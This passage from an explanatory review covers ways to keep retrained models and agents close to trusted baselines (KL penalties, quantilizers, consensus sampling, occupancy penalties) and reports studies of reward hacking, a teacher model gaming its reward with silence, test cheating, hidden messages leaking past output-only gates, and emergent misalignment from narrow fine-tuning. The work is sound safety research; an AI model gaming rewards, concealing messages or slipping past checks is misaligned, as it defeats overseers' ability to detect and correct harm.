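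*Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory*, by the same two researchers, attributes the problem to adversarial training between the policy and the shield, not to a structural cause. It proves that the best policy satisfying the safety condition never triggers the shield. This is nearly true by definition, and it doesn't show that training will find such a policy. The 36 percent after a fresh start suggests that frequent intervention is at least hard to avoid.

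How much a high intervention rate matters depends on the type of gate. A smallest-change filter may alter most actions only slightly, so the learned policy can still determine most of the behaviour. In a Simplex system, a rate of 70 percent would mean that the fallback is in control most of the time, and if the fallback is to brake, the car would be of little use.

A larger safety margin can reduce performance as much as frequent intervention does. On the two-joint arm, Cirrincione and Fagiolini's full system reduced the tracking error by 41 percent with the most favorable payload and friction, but this version made no allowance for errors in the learned model of the arm. When they added an allowance, the error was 6 percent higher than the baseline's. The safety condition also lacked a proof. They acknowledge that their statistical guarantee for the learned Lyapunov function becomes meaningless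 above ten dimensions, and the seven-joint arm's state has 35.

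## How can a language model be kept close to a trusted one?

Designers can limit how far a retrained language model moves from a trusted one without having to define which answers are harmful. This is useful because no formula can check a language model's answer the way a gate on a car can check an acceleration against the braking distance.

A language model writes an answer by drawing one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For a given prompt, the trusted baseline model therefore assigns every possible answer *y* a probability *P*(*y*), and the retrained model assigns it a probability *Q*(*y*). Bounding the correction then means limiting the distance between these two distributions.

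A limit on how much each token's probability can rise is much looser than the same limit on the whole answer. If each token can become up to 5 percent more probable than under the trusted model, a 500-token answer can become 39 billion times more probable. To keep the whole answer within a factor of 100, each token's probability could rise by only about 0.9 percent.

### Four distances

The likelihood ratio *Q*(*y*)/*P*(*y*) is how many times more probable an answer has become. Four common distances use it in different ways:

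$$\text{largest ratio} = \max_y \frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}$$

$$\text{KL divergence} = \sum_y Q(y)\,\ln\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}$$

$$\chi^2\ \text{divergence} = \sum_y Q(y)\left(\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}-1\right)$$

$$\text{total variation} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |Q(y)-P(y)|$$

The KL divergence averages, over the retrained model's answers, the logarithm of the ratio of the retrained model's probability for an answer to the trusted model's. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts one, so large ratios raise it much more. Total variation is the amount of probability that has moved from some answers to others, which equals the largest change in the probability of any set of answers.

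Suppose a policy scores the trusted model's answers and draws only from the best 1 percent. Each of those answers becomes 100 times as probable, so the largest ratio is 100, and all other answers become impossible. The KL divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, the chi-squared divergence is 99, and the total variation is 0.99. None of these three distances can be higher unless some ratio exceeds 100.

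Suppose the trusted model gives a harmful answer once in a million tries, and an engineer knows only one of the four distances. The table shows how likely a harmful answer could be under the retrained model. It also shows this for a harm that the trusted model produces once in a trillion tries.

| What the engineer knows | Baseline harm of 1 in a million | Baseline harm of 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
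| Total variation is 0.99 | 99% | 99% |
| KL divergence is 4.6 nats | 38% | 18% |
| Chi-squared divergence is 99 | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| No ratio exceeds 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 billion |

Let *p* be the probability of harm under the trusted model and *h* the probability under the retrained one. A total variation limit of 0.99 bounds the difference *h* − *p*, so if *p* is one in a million, *h* can be as high as 0.990001. A ratio limit of 100 makes each harmful answer at most 100 times as probable as under the trusted model, and summing over all harmful answers gives *h* ≤ 100*p*.

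For the other two distances, it helps to sort all answers into just two groups, harmful and harmless. Grouping answers can lower these divergences but never raise them, so the two-group version must also stay within the known value. For chi-squared this gives

$$\frac{(h-p)^2}{p(1-p)} \le 99, \qquad h \le p + \sqrt{99\,p(1-p)} \approx 0.00995$$

and for the KL divergence

$$h\ln\frac{h}{p} + (1-h)\ln\frac{1-h}{1-p} \le 4.6$$

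The two sides of the KL condition are equal at *h* ≈ 0.38. The bound is so weak because the natural logarithm of a million is only 13.8, so making a one-in-a-million harm certain would use only 13.8 nats. With a budget of 4.6 nats, a third of that, a model can do harm in 38 percent of its answers and otherwise behave exactly like the trusted model. To guarantee a harm rate of at most one in 10,000 from the KL divergence alone, an engineer would have to limit the divergence to 0.00036 nats.

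### The KL penalty in fine-tuning

Despite this weakness, KL is the distance that developers have mostly used. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. That score is a proxy reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, note that optimising it eventually makes the model write nonsense. Trainers therefore subtract a penalty:

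$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\big[\text{score}(y)\big] - \lambda\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

The baseline *P* is the model as it was before this stage of training. Laidlaw and colleagues describe this penalty as the industry standard. It takes little computation, because the trainer only has to add up the differences between the two models' log-probabilities for each token.

The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form:

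$$Q(y) \propto P(y)\,e^{\text{score}(y)/\lambda}$$

Each additional λ points of score multiplies an answer's relative probability by *e*, about 2.7. The penalty discourages distance from the trusted model but doesn't limit it, so a learner can exceed any given distance if the score is high enough. With λ = 0.1, making a one-in-a-million answer nearly certain adds 13.8 nats of divergence, for a penalty of 1.38 points. If the trusted model gives a harmful answer one time in a million, and the reward model scores harmful answers two points above all others, which score the same, the best policy gives a harmful answer 99.8 percent of the time. Doubling λ to 0.2 reduces this to 2 percent. A trainer who doesn't know how badly the reward model can err therefore has little basis for choosing λ.

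There is nevertheless a guarantee. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, proved that the penalised objective equals what the policy would earn if an adversary picked the worst change to the reward from a limited set. The average true reward can't fall below the penalised objective as long as the reward model's errors belong to that set. For other errors, the shortfall is at most

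$$\lambda\,\ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\big[e^{\text{error}(y)/\lambda}\big]$$

where the error is the amount by which the score exceeds the true reward. With λ = 0.1 and a reward model that is wrong only about one answer in a million, overrating those answers by 1 point costs at most 0.002 points. Overrating them by 1,000 points could cost almost 999. The KL penalty thus protects well against moderate errors in the score but hardly at all against a rare catastrophe that the reward model fails to recognise.

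### Quantilizers

The policy that draws from the best 1 percent is a quantilizer, a design by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests using the actions a human would be likely to take as the baseline, so that the result is a compromise between imitating a human and maximising a score. If *q* is the fraction it draws from, then for any cost *c* that is never negative,

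$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[c]$$

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/*q* times as probable as it is under the baseline, so its expected harm is at most 100 times the baseline's for *q* = 0.01 and 10 times for *q* = 0.1. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or that it exists. It also covers indirect routes to a high score, such as building another AI that maximises the score. If a human would almost never do this, the quantilizer will rarely do it either.

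No policy with this guarantee achieves a higher expected score than a quantilizer. If only one action incurs a cost, the guarantee limits that action's probability to 1/*q* times its baseline value. Any action could be the costly one, so the limit applies to every action. A policy therefore maximizes its expected score by giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows until the total reaches 1, as a quantilizer does.

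The guarantee need not reduce performance much. If the scores of the trusted model's outputs follow a normal distribution, the best 1 percent average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. The best policy with the same KL divergence of 4.6 nats averages 3.03. Giving up about an eighth of the gain lowers the worst-case probability of harm from 38 percent to one in 10,000. Tightening the KL limit to 0.00036 nats would give the same protection but a gain of only 0.03 standard deviations.

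A similar policy, which is easy to build, draws 100 answers from the trusted model and keeps the one with the highest score. The result can be harmful only if at least one of the 100 is harmful, so the probability of harm is still at most 100 times the trusted model's, whatever the scoring network has learned. The average gain in score is slightly lower, at 2.51 standard deviations. The amount of computation grows with the ratio limit, so a limit of a million would require a million draws.

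A quantilizer inherits the faults of its baseline. If 1 percent of the trusted model's answers are harmful and the score favours those, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 gives only harmful answers. It can also do badly when ordinary actions have large hidden benefits, a case Carey (2019) analysed in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* Suppose 99 percent of the baseline's actions bring a hidden benefit of 1, and the 1 percent with the highest scores do hidden harm of 99. The baseline's average hidden effect is zero, so it looks harmless, but the quantilizer does hidden harm of 99 every time. The bound on expected harm still holds, because the baseline's expected harm is 0.99 when the benefits are left out. If there is no cap on how much the score can underrate an action, only plain imitation of the baseline has a performance guarantee.

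Repeated decisions weaken the limit further. Suppose a harm requires three steps, and the baseline takes each one independently with a probability of one in 100, so the probability of the harm is one in a million. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately with *q* = 0.01 could make the harm certain, because it can multiply the probability of each step by 100. Choosing among complete three-step plans would limit the probability of the harm to one in 10,000. But sampling and scoring whole plans gets harder as tasks get longer, especially when later steps depend on what happens after earlier ones.

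Carey also tested quantilization on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In the first, a car had to get over a hill but was scored on moving right. In the second, a hopping robot was scored on leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which players can collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, a strategy the designer is assumed not to want. The baseline for each task was a set of games played by people, 380 for pinball and 3,835 for the hopping robot.

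Quantilizers did better than learners that simply maximised the score, all of which found the loopholes. But only the most selective quantilizer on the hopping robot, with *q* = 0.01, clearly beat plain imitation. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball. One likely reason for the weak results is that Carey trained networks to copy the highest-scoring games. Such a network only approximates a quantilizer, and nothing enforces the ratio limit on its actions.

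### Consensus sampling

Quantilizers need one model that somebody already trusts. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume instead that *s* out of *k* models are safe, without knowing which. Their method accepts an answer only if enough of the models could plausibly have written it:

1. The software picks one of the *k* models at random and draws an answer from it.
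2. It computes the probability that each of the *k* models gives to that answer.
3. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the *s* smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all *k*.
4. If it rejects the answer, it starts again, and after *R* rejections it abstains.

If three models, two of them safe, give an ordinary answer probabilities of 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012, the software accepts it 95 percent of the time when drawn. If the unsafe model gives a malicious answer a probability of 0.5 and each safe model gives it one in a million, the software draws that answer in about a sixth of the rounds but accepts only six in a million of those draws. The malicious answer therefore has a one-in-a-million chance of coming out in each round, the same as if the software had used a safe model alone.

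The general proof follows the same steps. The probability of returning an answer in one round is the average of the *s* smallest probabilities that the models assign to it, which can't be larger than the average over the *s* safe models. After *R* rounds, the risk is at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models. *R* therefore limits the increase in risk as the ratio limit does, and with *R* = 100, a baseline risk of harm of one in a million again becomes at most one in 10,000.

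This bound holds for any definition of harm, including harms that nobody can detect by reading the answer. Kalai and colleagues are mainly concerned with hidden messages and planted flaws in code, which can be provably undetectable from the output alone. A gate that only inspects outputs can't stop these, however capable it is, but comparing the probabilities that different models give an answer can, because a model that hides a message gives its encoded answer a much higher probability than the other models do.

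The method fails if the supposedly safe models are unsafe in the same way. To plant a secret trigger, an attacker has to put the same one in more than *k* − *s* models. But some prompts that make one language model misbehave also work on many others, and Kalai and colleagues expect less protection against those.

#### Abstentions

This method abstains as a fallback, and how often it does so depends on how much the models overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all answers, of the smaller of their two probabilities. If two of three models are safe and overlap by 0.2, the software abstains with a probability of at most 0.9<sup>*R*</sup>, where *R* is the number of rounds. Bringing this limit below 1 percent takes 44 rounds, which also makes the risk bound 44 times as large as it is for one round.

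Long answers can make the overlap tiny even when both models are harmless. One test by Kalai and colleagues uses two harmless sources of random bits, one that produces a 1 half the time and another that produces a 1 52 percent of the time. Their overlap is about 0.87 for strings of 64 bits, but it would be about 0.05 for 10,000 bits and less than one in a billion for 100,000. Two language models trained by different companies differ far more than these sources. The method therefore suits yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified answers, such as chemical formulas, better than essays or long programs.

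In a test with images, one of three sources hid a 20-digit credit card number in its pictures. The pictures looked ordinary, but a decoder recovered the number from all 150. Choosing a source at random would have returned a picture containing the number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no such pictures in 30 attempts. It abstained in 37 percent of attempts with one round and never abstained with four.

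Kalai and colleagues present this test as a sanity check, and it was an easy one. Both ordinary sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely, and the malicious source gave its own picture a probability of one, which made it easy to reject. The theoretical limit is more informative: unsafe models can leak at most log₂(*R* + 1) bits through an answer, or 2.3 bits with four rounds. Leaking the whole 67-bit number would therefore take at least 29 answers. This prevents a single reply from leaking the number, but it is little protection for a system that answers thousands of questions a day.

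*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes *Reliable Consensus Sampling*, a variant of consensus sampling that never abstains. After *R* rejections, the software returns one of the answers it has rejected. This adds a term to the risk bound, equal to the probability of *R* rejections times the probability that the answer then returned is unsafe. The proof treats this term as negligible because the models' overlap is above zero. But if the chance of acceptance is one in a million per round and *R* is 100, the software rejects all 100 draws 99.99 percent of the time. Nearly every answer it returns has then failed the safety check, and the bound guarantees little about the risk.

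#### One trusted model and one learned model

The method also works with one trusted model and one learned model, with *k* = 2 and *s* = 1. The software accepts an answer only to the extent that both models assign it probability, and the risk is at most *R* times the trusted model's, whatever the learned model does. If the learned model is a perfect quantilizer for the best 1 percent of the trusted model's answers, the two models overlap by 0.01. With 100 rounds, the software returns one of those answers 63 percent of the time and abstains the rest of the time.

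A hostile learned model can force the system to always abstain. Kalai and colleagues mention this as a weakness of setting *s* to 1, but it does little damage when people know which model is trusted. Instead of abstaining, the system can return a fresh answer from the trusted model, which raises the risk bound only from *R* to *R* + 1 times the baseline's risk. A hostile model can still waste computing time and make the system no better than its baseline, but it can't raise the risk above that bound.

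### Limiting the states a policy reaches

If a chatbot gives only one answer, limiting that answer's probability limits everything the model does. But an agent acts many times, and its actions change the situations it faces later. Suppose at each step the baseline has a 0.1 percent chance of entering a state it can't leave, and a learned policy raises this to 1 percent. The KL divergence between the two policies' choices at each step is only 0.014 nats, but over 100 steps the learned policy raises the chance of getting stuck from about 10 percent to 63 percent.

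Laidlaw and colleagues show the same effect in a simulation where a policy chooses insulin doses for patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the patient's health, and the proxy reward puts more weight on the cost of insulin. If a policy usually gives slightly less insulin than the baseline, each dose looks almost the same, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. They therefore compare how often each policy reaches each combination of state and action, called its occupancy measure. They prove that almost any penalty based only on action probabilities fails, in general, to guarantee an improvement in true reward.

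Their own guarantee starts from the reason people choose a proxy, which is that it correlates with the true reward in the situations that arise under the baseline. The correlation breaks down elsewhere. In ordinary traffic, for example, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. But a policy that controls a few self-driving cars can raise the average speed by blocking the on-ramps, which keeps the motorway clear while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

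Let *r* be that correlation under the baseline, and measure both gains over the baseline in standard deviations. The bound is

$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. The proof splits the proxy into *r* times the true reward plus an error, whose standard deviation is √(1 − *r*²). A change of policy can move the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The earlier bound on harm used the same fact: a one-in-a-million event has a standard deviation of 0.001, and 0.001 × √99 is about 0.01.

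The bound applies to quantilizers if the scores again follow a normal distribution. The last column of this table shows how good the proxy must be for the bound to guarantee any improvement in true reward.

| Policy draws from | Chi-squared | Proxy gain | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best half | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Best 10 percent | 9 | 1.75 | 0.81 |
| Best 1 percent | 99 | 2.67 | 0.96 |

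The correlation is hard to measure when the worst harms are rare. If a one-in-a-million event lowers the true reward by 1,000 times its ordinary standard deviation, that event accounts for about half the total variance. A sample of 10,000 answers from the baseline would have a 1 percent chance of containing it. In the other 99 percent of cases, an engineer would measure a correlation that is much too high.

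Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on misleading proxies in five settings: traffic, insulin, lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic, a chatbot, and a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs. Higher numbers are better, so negative numbers are better the closer they are to zero.

| Setting | Baseline | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
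|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up much worse than its baseline. A KL penalty on actions prevented this but brought almost no gain on the pandemic task and none on the insulin task. Extending the penalty to states achieved 86 percent of the possible gain on the insulin task. It achieved only 11 percent on the pandemic task, probably because good lockdown rules are very different from the baseline's, so any penalty for leaving the baseline keeps the learner away from them.

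Penalising states alone was less reliable. It did best in the pandemic environment but did not beat the penalties on actions in the traffic environment. In traffic, the chi-squared version barely improved on the baseline, and the KL version's results varied so much between runs that at least one run must have gone badly wrong.

For the chatbot, the states add nothing because the conversation ends after one answer, so the 16.94 comes from a chi-squared penalty on the answers. Its lead over the KL penalty is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The "true" reward came from a larger reward model, because nobody can compute the real one.

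These results somewhat overstate how well all the penalties work, because each number comes from the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A designer who could measure the true reward that well would not need a proxy. The penalty on states also lacks the hard guarantee of a ratio limit. No formula gives the occupancy measure of a large policy, so Laidlaw and colleagues train another network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and estimate the distance from its output. If that network fails to detect a new kind of behaviour, the learner receives no penalty for it.

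## How can a learner do harm without breaking its limit?

An agent can obey a limit on every action and still behave very differently from its baseline. The permitted increases in probability multiply across actions, as they do across the tokens of an answer. If each action may be at most 1.1 times as probable as it is under the baseline, a sequence of 100 actions can become 1.1<sup>100</sup>, or about 13,800, times as probable. A harmful sequence that the baseline produces once in a million tasks could then occur in more than 1 percent of tasks.

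The remedy is to set one limit for the whole task. Software can keep a running product of the ratios and cap each new action at whatever remains of the total, so the agent can save its allowance for the few decisions where it helps most. But an agent usually carries out many tasks. Suppose the limit is a factor of 100 per task, and the baseline does harm in one task in a million. Over 10,000 tasks, the chance of at least one harmful outcome is about 1 percent for the baseline and up to 63 percent for the agent. Sharing a single factor of 100 evenly across all 10,000 tasks would let probabilities rise by only about 0.05 percent in each.

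The same accumulation affects the training of language models. The version of a model that writes the practice answers usually differs slightly from the version that the trainer is updating, and the method relies on the two being close. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the versions differ by at most 0.0001 nats at each token of a 4,096-token answer. The classical bound on the error in the predicted improvement is then 1,677, although the reward can't exceed 1. The paper's own best bounds for this example are between 4 and 8, still too large to be useful.

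Li and colleagues therefore discard a whole answer from training if the divergence at any one token is too large. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), a method for training agents, instead discards a run when the average drift per token passes a threshold. Averaging makes runs of different lengths comparable, but total drift can still grow with the length of the run, so the threshold would not cap the risk of a long task.

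### Staying close to an imitation

A limit on the whole task still depends on the baseline. For a language model, the trusted policy is often that of careful human writers, and the baseline is a network trained to imitate them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a learner's policy can stay close to the network's and still be far from the writers'.

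Suppose a careful assistant would never send out a client's password, but a model trained to imitate the assistant gives this action a probability of one in 1,000, because its training data can't rule it out. The imitation is still excellent, with a KL divergence of only 0.001 nats measured from the assistant to the imitation. A learner that always sends the password has a divergence of 6.9 nats from the imitation, which is within a limit of 10 nats. The learner's divergence from the assistant is infinite, because the assistant's probability of sending the password is zero. Training heavily penalises an imitator for failing to predict something the assistant does, but hardly at all for giving a little probability to things the assistant never does.

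More data might seem to solve this. Cohen and colleagues proved that it helps very little for an idealised imitator called Solomonoff induction. This imitator considers every computer program that could have produced the person's behaviour so far, and it halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any program that predicts the person well. Alter it so that it behaves the same until some new event happens, then switches to actions that earn nearly the highest possible reward.
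2. Until the event happens, the original and the altered program make identical predictions, so no amount of data can favour one over the other.
3. The altered program is longer only by the code that describes the event, the reward and the search for good actions. If this took 20 bits, the altered program would keep about a millionth of the original's weight.
4. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of about one in a million. A learner can adopt that behaviour for at most 13.9 nats, however long it continues.

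The event has to be new, but new events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. To illustrate, they compare the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time last month with the simplest new thing in your second month of life. They cite self-driving cars as a practical parallel, because these still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

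How much the theorem matters in practice depends on how many bits the extra code takes. At 1,000 bits, the theorem would guarantee only that the switch needs at most 693 nats of KL divergence, and a limit of 20 nats might well prevent it. The theorem also shows only that a suitable policy exists, not that training will find it. And the policy is dangerous only if nearly maximal reward requires harmful behaviour, which Cohen and colleagues assume on the basis of earlier work. They don't blame the choice of KL divergence, since under a limit on total variation, only the actions with the highest expected reward gain probability, even when the baseline is a perfect copy of the trusted policy.

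### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested whether a real language model has this weakness by training a learner to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, a model trained only to predict text, generated the student's lines and served as the baseline for the teacher's. A small network scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and this score was the learner's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

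A fixed penalty for divergence was hard to tune. Either the learner found a high-scoring strategy and the penalty became negligible, or the penalty was so strong that the learner never started learning. The researchers therefore built a hard limit into the network that capped the learner's total KL divergence in each conversation at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

With a limit of 20 nats, the learner used much of it in the first few turns to switch to silence. The student replied with silence too, which counts as neutral and earns 0.5. After a few empty turns, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so staying silent used almost none of the remaining limit. The learner also changed from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies, and therefore more reward, into the 256 tokens. A limit of 10 nats was too small for the learner to change the spacing or make sure that the replies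 were empty, but it used nearly all of that limit trying and partly succeeded.

When conversations were longer but the total budget stayed the same, empty messages were about as frequent for the 10-nat learner and more frequent for the 20-nat learner, even though the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to count total divergence rather than divergence per token.

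They also had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often the policy named first won.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the baseline | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against the baseline | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

A budget of 10 nats lets a learner always do something that the baseline does in only one conversation out of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would contain a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the learner had moved further from human teachers than from the baseline that imitates them. That is plausible, but they did not measure how human teachers behave.

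The experiment supports only part of the theory. It does not test the prediction that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple, because silence is simple for reasons other than earning the most reward. The researchers also say that their model and training were too weak to produce the full failure, and the only harm here was that the teacher was rude. They left out one of the four 10-nat runs because its learner had not learned to earn as much reward as the others. The remaining runs are good evidence that a learner can make a lasting change in its behaviour that counts against its limit only once.

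### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the baseline with a more pessimistic imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda described in 2022. It keeps a set of models that each plausibly explain the person's past behaviour, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the imitator gives it 0.3, and if any model gives it zero, the imitator does too. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

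If the set includes the true model of the person, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. A learner within 10 nats of this imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the person, and cannot do anything the person would never do. The designer can enlarge the set until it is as likely as desired to include the true model, but a larger set produces more disagreement and more requests for help.

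The probability of asking for help falls to zero over time, but it may fall slowly. The proof is consistent with a probability of about 1 percent after a million decisions. Cohen and colleagues also expect any limit that rules out radically inhuman behaviour to restrict some superhuman abilities.

Nobody can run this imitator yet, because it has to weigh an unlimited number of possible models. A few separately trained networks could stand in for them, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover every relevant possibility. Consensus sampling is a related method that can run on existing models. In its strictest form, it too weights answers by the lowest probability that any model gives them. Kalai and colleagues leave open how to extend it to agents that act many times.

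*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) keeps the request for help but drops the limit on divergence. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its model of the world allows for a huge loss, −*L*. The agent learns from experience that familiar situations are safe, but it can't rule out the loss in a new one. It hands control to a trusted mentor whenever the reward it expects falls to −1 or below. If *L* is 1,000, a 0.2 percent chance of a permanent loss is enough to make the agent hand over control.

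If *L* is large enough, the agent provably never causes a given kind of event before a mentor does. The required *L* doubles with each extra bit needed to describe the event. The agent also learns to do about as well as its best mentor and needs the mentors less and less often. But it treats good and bad surprises alike, so it may never achieve something that none of its mentors can. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) develops a related theory of agents that ask a mentor for help in settings where mistakes are permanent.

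Neither Ebtekar and Cohen's agent nor the pessimistic imitator can be computed exactly. Both answer the 2024 argument in theory, but neither gives developers a baseline they can use today.

### Rare and enormous errors in the score

Even a perfect baseline does not correct errors in the proxy reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy as the true value of an answer plus an error, and shows that the usefulness of a KL limit depends on how rare the largest errors are. Extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one.

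Suppose the chance that one of the baseline's answers has an error above *t* is 1/*t*². Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million answers. If a learner gives such answers 1 percent of the time and otherwise copies the baseline, its average score rises by more than 10 points, but its KL divergence from the baseline is only 0.08 nats. Exploiting rarer, larger errors requires even less divergence. If the learner gives an answer with an error above a million once in 100,000 times, its average score also rises by more than 10 points, but the divergence is only 0.00015 nats. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 10 points would require a divergence of 50 nats.

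The true value barely changes because the learner copies the baseline nearly all the time. The high score is then mostly useless, but it becomes dangerous if answers with extreme errors do extreme damage. Kwa and colleagues note that the weakness remains when the KL penalty applies to the states a policy reaches. They also prove a similar result for a policy that keeps only answers above a score threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, a very strict threshold selects for error, with no real gain in true value. A quantilizer's ratio limit would still bound the harm.

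The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seem to be light-tailed. One model's scores looked roughly normal for text written by a chat model, although its scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring input for 1 percent of answers would have taken 13.35 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03 points. But they tested only two fairly small reward models, and a light-tailed score suggests but does not prove a light-tailed error. Their proof that light tails lead to good outcomes also assumes that the error is independent of the true value, which they think is false in practice.

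The known remedy is to cap each answer's score, because a bounded score cannot have a heavy tail. Capping only the average does not work, since a learner can still reach that cap with a few extreme answers.

A cap does not prevent ordinary cheating either. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that with a pass-or-fail score, the best policy under a KL penalty raises the probability of every passing answer to a given prompt by the same factor. Suppose the baseline passes a programming test 1 percent of the time, and one pass in 20 is a cheat. If the best policy passes 99 percent of the time, it cheats in about 5 percent of its answers, up from 0.05 percent for the baseline. Because the penalty preserves the baseline's ratio of honest passes to cheats, reducing the cheating requires a better test or a baseline that cheats less.

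Designers can also make the reward model more cautious, so that it doesn't overrate unfamiliar answers. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a policy trained on such a model did better without a KL penalty, while a policy trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty.

### Limits on the wrong quantity

A limit may restrict something only loosely related to harm. In the insulin simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues, a penalty on changes to each dose did not keep the patient's blood sugar close to its level under the baseline. A limit on how much retraining may change a language model's weights, the numbers inside the network, could have the same problem.

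Research on emergent misalignment shows why this is a poor safeguard. In emergent misalignment, a model that learns a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated, harmless questions. The change to the weights can be very simple. In one common method, the trainer leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction, called an adapter. A 5,000-by-5,000 weight matrix contains 25 million numbers, but a rank-1 adapter for it is the product of one column and one row, so 10,000 numbers determine it.

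*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports that rank-1 adapters in only a few layers were enough to cause emergent misalignment, even in models with half a billion weights, citing 2025 work by Turner and colleagues and by Soligo and colleagues. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect in a model with 14 billion weights by training a single rank-1 adapter on risky financial advice.

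Rao and colleagues also found that the effect was sensitive to superficial features of the data. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to cure the model and even protect it against further bad training, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Most of the apparent cure disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths. "Rank-1" describes the form of the change, not its size. The researchers used a scaling factor of 256, so an adapter with few adjustable numbers could still greatly change what the network computed.

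In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained the same 32-billion-weight model on the same 6,000 pieces of insecure code in two ways, then asked it questions unrelated to code. With a rank-32 adapter, 3.4 percent of the answers were misaligned, compared with only 0.3 percent when training could change every weight. But when the training data was openly harmful medical advice, changing every weight produced about 19 percent. How freely training can change the weights therefore does not by itself predict the harm, and Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the size of the change does not explain the difference either.

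These percentages should be read with some caution, because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that measured rates depend heavily on which judge scores the answers and where researchers set the threshold. The comparison between the two training methods is more reliable, because Drake and Eberstadt used the same judge for both. A larger adapter can still do more damage. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026), rank-1 adapters left about half of a model's bias towards harmless tasks in place, while rank-32 adapters removed far more.

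The better approach is to limit what the model does. Kaczér and colleagues found that a KL penalty for departing from the original model suppressed emergent misalignment but made the model worse at learning an artificial arithmetic task, probably because the task required behaviour unlike the original model's. The penalty also worked on other questions in their experiments, but this isn't guaranteed because they computed it on the fine-tuning examples.

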